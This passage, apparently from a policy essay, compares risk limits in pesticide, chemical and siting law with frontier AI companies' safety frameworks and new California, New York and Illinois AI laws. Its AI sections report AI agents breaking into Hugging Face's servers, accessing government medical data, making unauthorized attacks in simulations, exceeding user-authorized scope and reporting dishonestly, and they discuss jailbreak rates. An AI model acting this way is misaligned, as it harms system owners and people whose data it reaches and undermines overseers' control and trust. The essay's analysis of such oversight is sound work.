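Labels have caused more litigation. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers claimed that a weedkiller had damaged their crops even though its label recommended it for all peanut-growing areas. The Supreme Court held that a state-law duty to warn counts as a labeling requirement, but that a lawsuit may proceed if the duty is no broader than the federal ban on misleading or inadequate labels. Many courts then allowed people with cancer to sue Monsanto, the maker of the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, for failing to warn them.

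John Durnell, one of them, had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that Monsanto had to use the label EPA had approved, and EPA had repeatedly found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. A verdict that required a warning would therefore add to the federal requirements. He distinguished *Bates* because that case concerned the product's effectiveness, and EPA reviews safety but not effectiveness claims when it approves a label. He also relied on *Riegel*, the catheter case, because the federal law on medical devices has a nearly identical preemption clause.

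Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She argued that Durnell's claim matched the federal ban on inadequate warnings and that EPA's approval of a label did not create a separate requirement. According to News From The States, she thought the majority had wrongly put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection.

The majority answered that anyone with new evidence can petition EPA to change a label and go to court if the agency refuses. That remedy can prevent future harm, but it does not compensate someone who already has cancer. It also makes the quality of EPA's judgment more important. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's most recent glyphosate decision, yet the approved label remained in force and now blocks claims like Durnell's.

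WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* reported that the ruling could significantly narrow Monsanto's liability in tens of thousands of cases. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the ruling as narrower, covering claims over health warnings that EPA had assessed and found unnecessary. Claims that a pesticide was defectively designed probably survive, because *Bates* held that such claims do not impose labeling requirements.

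Kavanaugh noted that a state could still "outright ban a pesticide within its borders". Missouri's legislature could therefore prohibit Roundup, even though a Missouri jury cannot penalize Monsanto for leaving out a cancer warning. The rule for cars is nearly the opposite, because a jury can often demand a safety device that a state legislature cannot.

Justice Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether an agency's decision, as opposed to a law passed by Congress, should be able to preempt state law. If the Court ruled that it cannot, Congress would have to write many more federal ceilings itself.

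### The 2016 toxic-substances reform

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals other than pesticides, foods and drugs, worked badly for decades. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and a federal appeals court struck down most of it in 1991 because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. EPA hardly tried to restrict other existing chemicals after that, so states began to restrict some themselves, including certain flame retardants.

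Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk." If it does, EPA must write a rule that reduces the risk until it is no longer unreasonable, and cost can influence which restrictions it chooses. Congress did not set a numerical limit for unreasonable risk. In its evaluations, EPA has generally used a cancer-risk benchmark of one in 10,000 for workers and a range from one in 10,000 to one in a million for consumers and the general public.

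EPA's benchmark for workers is ten times stricter than OSHA's, and the two agencies' limits can differ even more. In 2024 EPA set a workplace limit of 2 ppm for the uses it did not ban of methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, while OSHA's limit was 25 ppm. Even within one level of government, a worker's protection can depend on which agency has acted most recently.

The reform changes the states' powers as EPA works through a high-priority chemical:

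| Stage of federal review | What a state may do about the risks and uses under review |
|---|---|
| Before EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation | Adopt new restrictions |
| From publication of the scope until EPA finishes the evaluation or its deadline passes, usually about three years at most | Enforce existing restrictions but adopt no new ones without a waiver |
| After EPA finds an unreasonable risk, while it writes its rule | Adopt new restrictions again |
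| After EPA issues a final rule or finds no unreasonable risk | Neither adopt nor enforce different restrictions, unless an exception applies |

The pause prevents a state from acting just before EPA reaches a conclusion. Critics objected that it also blocks a state when the federal government has made a chemical a priority but has not yet protected anyone from it. The deadline limits this problem by preventing a slow agency from extending the pause indefinitely.

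Congress preserved restrictions that states imposed before April 22, 2016, and any action under a state law that was in effect on August 31, 2003. Because of the 2003 date, Proposition 65 still applies, including to chemicals that California lists in the future. States may also copy federal restrictions and enforce them, require companies to report information, and hear injury lawsuits.

Any state can request a waiver, whereas only California can for car emissions. During the pause, EPA must grant one if the state's concern about the chemical rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor conflict with federal law. If EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, the state may go ahead. After a final federal decision, the state must also show compelling conditions, and EPA may still refuse.

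### REACH and its emergency brake

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Since 2007, REACH has required companies to register most substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year and to supply safety data. The European Chemicals Agency manages the system. The European Commission decides on restrictions after scientific committees give opinions and member states vote.

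REACH permits a restriction when a substance poses an "unacceptable risk" that needs action across the EU. As with aircraft, the law does not define this with a number, but the agency's guidance mentions one in 100,000 for workers and one in a million for the general public as indicative tolerable cancer risks. For the most hazardous substances, companies need an authorisation. If a substance has no safe level, they can get authorisation only by showing that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative is available.

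Because REACH is an internal-market law, a member state generally cannot block a substance that complies with it, except where REACH has not harmonised the rules. Under Article 129, the safeguard clause, a government with good reason to believe that urgent action is essential may impose a temporary measure. It must immediately inform the Commission, which has 60 days to authorise the measure or order its withdrawal. If the measure restricts a substance, the government must then start the process for an EU-wide restriction within three months.

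France used the clause in 2013 against insulation made from shredded paper. Manufacturers had added ammonium salts as a flame retardant, and the insulation could release ammonia gas into homes. The Commission authorised the French measure that October, and in 2016 the EU adopted a restriction for all member states. Under the clause, France could act quickly but then had to defend its view before the other member states.

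EU law on worker protection sets minimum standards, so member states may set stricter workplace limits than the EU's. The EU limit for benzene in workplace air has been 0.2 ppm since April 2026, a fifth of OSHA's limit.

### One in a million near Dutch homes

The Netherlands sets a national limit on the risk of a fatal accident near chemical plants, fuel depots and similar sites. A person who stayed unprotected at the same spot all year must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident at the site. In the 1980s, the government started from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about one in 10,000 a year for children aged 10 to 14. It decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1%:

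1 in 10,000 × 1% = 1 in 1,000,000 per year

Over 70 years, the Dutch limit comes to about one in 14,300. This is slightly stricter than EPA's presumed maximum for factory air emissions, though the Dutch figure is for sudden death and EPA's is for cancer. After a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed 23 people, the Dutch government wrote the limit into a binding decree. The limit is now part of the country's Environment and Planning Act.

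The Dutch national government also prescribes how to calculate the risk. The calculation produces a line on a map around each site. When municipalities and provinces grant permits and plan land use, they may not allow new homes, schools or hospitals inside the line. A town can keep houses farther away, but it cannot move the line closer to the site and accept more risk to residents in exchange for jobs. British planners, by contrast, can usually disregard HSE's advice on similar risks.

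The Dutch were more flexible about accidents that kill many people at once. For years they used a guide value of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least ten people and one in ten million for those that kill at least 100, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowered the guide value 100-fold. At 50 deaths, the same formula gives one in 2.5 million a year, compared with HSE's one in 5,000. But HSE's figure is an upper limit, whereas a Dutch local authority could exceed the guide value if it publicly justified doing so. The national government fixed the risk to each individual but gave local authorities some discretion over the risk of large accidents.

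### An international list without a common risk limit

Some chemicals travel so far that no country can protect itself from them alone. The 2001 Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly, build up in living things and cross borders in air, water and migrating animals. Its more than 180 parties agree on a list of substances to eliminate or restrict. The original list had twelve, including DDT and PCBs.

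The Stockholm Convention's numerical criteria describe the chemical. For example, a substance counts as persistent if more than half of it remains in water after two months or in soil after six. A scientific committee then judges whether long-range transport is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. Countries don't have to agree on an acceptable number of deaths or cancers, which probably makes agreement easier among those with very different incomes and needs. The convention still allows DDT to control the mosquitoes that spread malaria, because in some places the disease is a greater danger than the pesticide.

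Parties keep considerable control. A country can reject a new listing within a year, or declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only with its express consent. Many listings also include temporary exemptions for particular uses.

In 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to list chlorpyrifos for elimination, with exemptions, seven years after Hawaii passed its ban. The United States signed the convention in 2001 but has never ratified it, so the listing does not bind the United States.

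## Developers' own risk thresholds for frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI models currently decide how much risk those models may pose. Many publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to publish such a framework, and twelve of them had done so by late 2025. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. An aircraft manufacturer also does much of its own testing, but it cannot sell the airplane until a regulator certifies it.

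### How the frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An internal group advises on safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the advice.

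Anthropic has rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often, and the newest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped a commitment to pause training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Also since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects company directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic now publishes these reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals.

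However, a risk estimate does not set a limit on acceptable risk, and the company still produces the estimate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A company that sets its own rule can also relax it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It argued that more time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be true, but Anthropic did not need approval from anyone outside the company to make the change.

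*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve companies and describes the version of Google DeepMind's framework in force in late 2025. That framework was the only one to cover all four risks examined: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind matched its thresholds to levels of security against model theft, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It was less definite about safeguards against misuse, which it listed as measures it "may include". It declined to say what risk it would accept from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

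Some capability thresholds contain numbers. One criterion for OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. These figures measure capability, as the three-kilowatt rule for the gas heater measures power, and do not limit the probability of deaths.

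### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply a Critical threshold in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the threshold and required stronger safeguards. By late September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The company had rated the model, chosen the extra safeguards and decided they were sufficient, a degree of control similar to Boeing's over how it classified an MCAS failure.

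Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. The breach happened during testing, so a limit that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

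On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

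Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. The best model on the market attracts customers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic as soon as they heard of the delay. A competitor in the same position might not hold back. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

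The episode is decent evidence that a company will sometimes enforce its standards to its own disadvantage, since OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its developer conference. It is weaker evidence that the standards were right. Jain's reasons rested on a comparison with the model's predecessor, which was a doubtful benchmark. Jackson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

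In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support", and to press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It does not defend leaving each company to its own rules. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California and EU requirements. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

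### No company states a probability

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two more researchers then checked the scores for consistency.

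Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Scores for stating a risk tolerance were much worse. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost every other company scored below 10%. Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But none of the twelve paired the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept, and none documented how it chose its tolerance. None set measurable requirements for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

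The assessment covers only written commitments, so a company with good practices and thin documents would score badly. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Campos and Papadatos worked on both the assessment and the risk management framework that supplied its criteria, so a low score partly measures how far a company departs from their own proposal. The finding about missing probabilities doesn't depend much on the scoring, though, because readers can check the documents themselves. Anthropic's overall score is out of date because it predates version 3.0.

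### The proposal to start from risk

The debate over whether to state risk tolerance as a probability largely goes back to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They use "risk threshold" to mean a risk tolerance. They proposed setting the tolerance first, then mapping the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and then identifying the capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance. Companies would still base most release decisions on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide what safety measures plants need.

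A company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Expressing its risk tolerance in expected deaths or dollars would reveal the difference. Setting that tolerance in advance also makes it harder for the company to look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the threshold, because it depends on contested judgments such as how much to value a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. The regulator could be a state agency, a national one or an EU office, but the paper's discussion of scope gives some reason to prefer a higher level of government. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm anywhere in the world, since companies sell their models globally and a cyberattack can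 hit any connected system. A state that counted only deaths within its own borders would accept too much risk for people elsewhere.

Later researchers made the proposal more concrete. Campos and colleagues proposed that a company pause if it could not provide the safeguards its risk tolerance requires. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advised companies and governments to leave a margin of safety for estimation errors and to involve a wide range of groups in setting thresholds. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the gap between capability and actual risk as an open problem in the field.

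### From a tolerance to a capability threshold

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a developer's model leads to a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. British authorities have used the same figure as the upper limit for accidents of that size in the transport of dangerous substances. The scenario below is invented:

- Five groups a year seriously try to get the model's help with a biological weapon.
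- The safeguards fail to stop one group in 50.
- The help raises a group's chance of producing a working weapon by some amount, p.
- One working weapon in ten kills at least 1,000 people.

5 × 1/50 × p × 1/10 = p/100 per year

p/100 ≤ 1/10,000, so p ≤ 1/100

The capability threshold is therefore an increase of one percentage point in a group's chance of success. To test whether a model reaches it, the developer could ask volunteer teams to attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty with an unrestricted version of the model. If a team without the model would almost never succeed, about 300 teams with it would all have to fail before the developer could be 95% confident that the model was below the threshold.

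The number of groups is probably the hardest input to estimate. The table shows what happens if the true figure is ten times lower or higher.

| Groups that try each year | Capability threshold (added chance of success) | Failed test attempts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 10 percentage points | About 30 |
| 5 | 1 percentage point | About 300 |
| 50 | 0.1 percentage points | About 3,000 |

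If the model raises the chance of success by three percentage points and there is one group every two years, the developer could release it with its existing safeguards. With five groups a year, the safeguards could fail no more than once in 150 attempts. With 50 groups a year, they could fail no more than once in 1,500, and would need to be 30 times as strong as they are now. The safeguards required therefore depend on the number of groups, which the developer has little means of knowing.

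Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know more about AI models' capabilities and use, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors. A national government could supply a better estimate of how many groups are trying to cause harm, but most US states could not.

The choice of tolerance can change the result even more than the estimates do. Switzerland treats an accident that kills 1,000 people at a fixed installation as unacceptable if its frequency exceeds one in a billion per year. With that limit, the capability threshold in the example would be an added chance of one in ten million, which no practical test could detect. A regulator that copies a figure from another industry therefore still has to choose which industry and country to take it from.

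The regulator also has to decide what the limit covers. If five developers each used their full limit of one in 10,000, the combined risk would be about one in 2,000. American rocket regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator that kept the same limit but applied it to fewer hazards or to each developer separately would allow more total risk without appearing to.

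### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Frontier AI has no accident record like the one used to set aviation's limits, so risk estimates depend on models and expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against their proposal. For now, they would let a risk tolerance inform a decision but not determine it. For example, exceeding the limit could oblige a company to notify its regulator or bring in outside testers. They also recommend collecting data on near misses and small harms, a category that now includes the Hugging Face breach. Collecting this data requires companies to report promptly, and Jackson says OpenAI seems to have waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

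Regulators had poor evidence when they set limits for drug impurities and aircraft failures, and they relied partly on rough assumptions, but the limits still gave companies a common standard. A mistaken impurity limit might cause a few extra cancers, and regulators could then tighten it, but tightening a limit for AI after a model has helped cause a pandemic may be too late.

Misuse creates a further problem because attackers, unlike mechanical faults, adapt and look for weak points. In statistical certification, an authority sets a maximum failure rate and testers run enough trials to show that a system is below it. This works best when the trials resemble real use. If none of 3,000 attempted jailbreaks succeeds, the safeguards probably fail less than once in 1,000 attempts of the same kind. But if somebody then posts a new jailbreak online that works every time and stays available for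 one week a year, it alone produces an average failure rate of about 2%, the figure in the example above. The true rate would be higher if attackers waited for that week.

The usual response to jailbreaks is to fix them faster. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to monitor conversations for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly, in addition to filtering requests and responses in real time. A regulator could limit how long a known jailbreak may keep working. That time is much easier to measure than the yearly probability of an attack.

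Capability tests have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such conclusions required more subjective judgment than it would like. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. However, it notes that making safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is difficult because new abilities emerge as models improve.

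A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators verify the figures and assigning each step of a scenario to a different assessor. An expert who estimates only how hard it is to acquire a pathogen, for example, can't easily adjust the final result to meet the limit. This would help with deliberate bias, but not with scenarios nobody has imagined.

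### Baselines that move with competitors

For risks that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase that a model causes, often called its marginal risk. They would express this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the increase should be measured against a world without AI, the company's own previous model or the models its competitors already sell.

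Some companies' thresholds depend on how much risk their own model would add. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a comparable clause. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

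A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's restraint prevents little harm and may lose the market to a less careful competitor. But small increases compound. If each new release adds 10% to the risk left by the previous one, the total after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original, even though every company could truthfully say it had added only 10%.

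Fixing the baseline at a particular date would stop this drift. A company can fix its own baseline but cannot hold its competitors to it, so the rule needs an authority that covers all of them. A government has the same problem with developers outside its jurisdiction.

### The charge that AI companies have lowered the standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that developers and AI safety organizations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism". Nuclear and defense systems have to meet risk thresholds that society has broadly accepted. In their view, AI developers justify laxer thresholds by citing an arms race and speculative existential risks, and so take a decision about human lives away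 from democratic institutions. They are especially concerned about military uses of AI.

The findings on company frameworks support much of this. An aircraft manufacturer that described its safety target only as avoiding "severe harm" would not get a certificate. But aviation practice is less numerical than the comparison suggests, since the FAA relies on judgment for pilot error and on disciplined development for complex software.

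Established methods also assume that engineers know what a system is for. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to the context in which a system will be deployed. A braking system has such a context, but a general-purpose model may both answer medical questions and write code for a power company. Khlaaf and West's demand is easiest to meet for a particular use, such as a model inside a weapons system, where an authority can apply existing limits. For a general release, someone would first have to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf and West about much of the method, but they too would leave the final choice of acceptable risk to public authorities.

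## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but none sets a risk tolerance. The laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but let each developer decide how much risk its framework allows. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect in January 2027.

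### What the three laws require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a template common to all three states' laws. Coverage depends on two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the main duties fall on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards they apply, and how they review those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

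Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the act, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable. A one-in-ten chance of killing 51 people is surely material, but the statutes don't specify whether a one-in-10,000 chance is. A developer may also release a model that crosses one of its own thresholds, unless its framework forbids it. A similar law for gas heaters would require manufacturers to publish how they decide when a heater is too dangerous and fine them for not following that method, but it wouldn't limit the number of deaths.

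| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Capability thresholds | Developer chooses and publishes them | Same | Same |
| Risk tolerance | None | None | None |
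| Outside audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write regulations. That office could demand fuller disclosures, but it would probably need new legislation to cap the probability of a catastrophe, because the New York act sets no limit on the risk developers may take. California's emergency services office has a much narrower power to make rules about incident reports.

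Illinois's main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins (2026) describe as a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. An auditor who checks whether a company has kept its promises can catch a company that skips its own tests, but not one whose tests are too easy. California addressed auditing separately in 2026 with two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they create a state-recognized auditing scheme that includes independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems.

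### The stricter standards that California and New York dropped

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down completely.

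Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also proposed a Frontier Model Division within the state government to review developers' annual certifications. Lawmakers removed the division from the bill before the final vote.

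Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones in riskier settings could be just as dangerous, and he wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities develop. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold, so his first objection applies equally to it.

SB 53 grew out of a report that Newsom commissioned from experts after the veto. In *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies then lobbied to weaken it further.

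New York enacted a ban on unreasonably risky releases, then repealed it. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text in full and replaced it with a transparency law. Hochul signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

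Neither ban set a probability at which a risk became unreasonable. Federal laws on vehicles and toxic chemicals also use "unreasonable risk", but an expert agency interprets the phrase before the courts do. A New York judge would have had to decide whether, say, a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths was unreasonable, with no agency finding to start from. Courts answer similar questions in negligence cases, though usually after someone has been hurt. The bans would at least have let a public authority challenge a developer's judgment that its model was safe enough to release. Under the current laws, the authority is mostly limited to challenging whether the developer disclosed that judgment honestly and followed its own rules.

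### Complying with a weak framework

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for that approach. Critics often cite xAI, now part of SpaceX, as an example. In xAI's August 2025 framework, the test for the risk of losing control of a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, and a MASK score is also weak evidence of whether a model would try to escape human control. But the framework would probably have satisfied SB 53 on loss of control, because it included a threshold and a way of measuring it.

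New York asks developers to describe in detail how they handle each topic, which may make a very short framework harder to defend. California has yet to decide how much detail is necessary, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. They defend the basic design of California's law, in which companies choose their own methods and the government verifies their claims, because it produces evidence for later and possibly stricter rules. That is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, but it depends on the state being able to verify the claims.

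The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that California's SB 53 would be an adequate federal standard. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group says it expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law binds developers to their own promises, so it is also hardest on those that promise the most. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. In September the group accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of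 control (Forlini, 2026).

Even a proven violation costs a company little. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover.

### Enforcement so far

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The state concluded that the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to report catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and model deception that materially increases catastrophic risk.

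Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks the state should have kept the earlier one, SB 1047. He has a good argument, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

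California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, misled the public about its safeguards and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

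Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding information from investigators. If true, this weakens the case for a law that depends on disclosure.

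The nuisance claim could have the larger effect on residual risk. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. If the case goes to judgment, a San Francisco court may have to decide how much danger a developer can impose on outsiders while it tests a model, which the legislature avoided deciding in SB 53. OpenAI would probably have to apply any order to all its testing, since it doesn't develop separate models for Californians.

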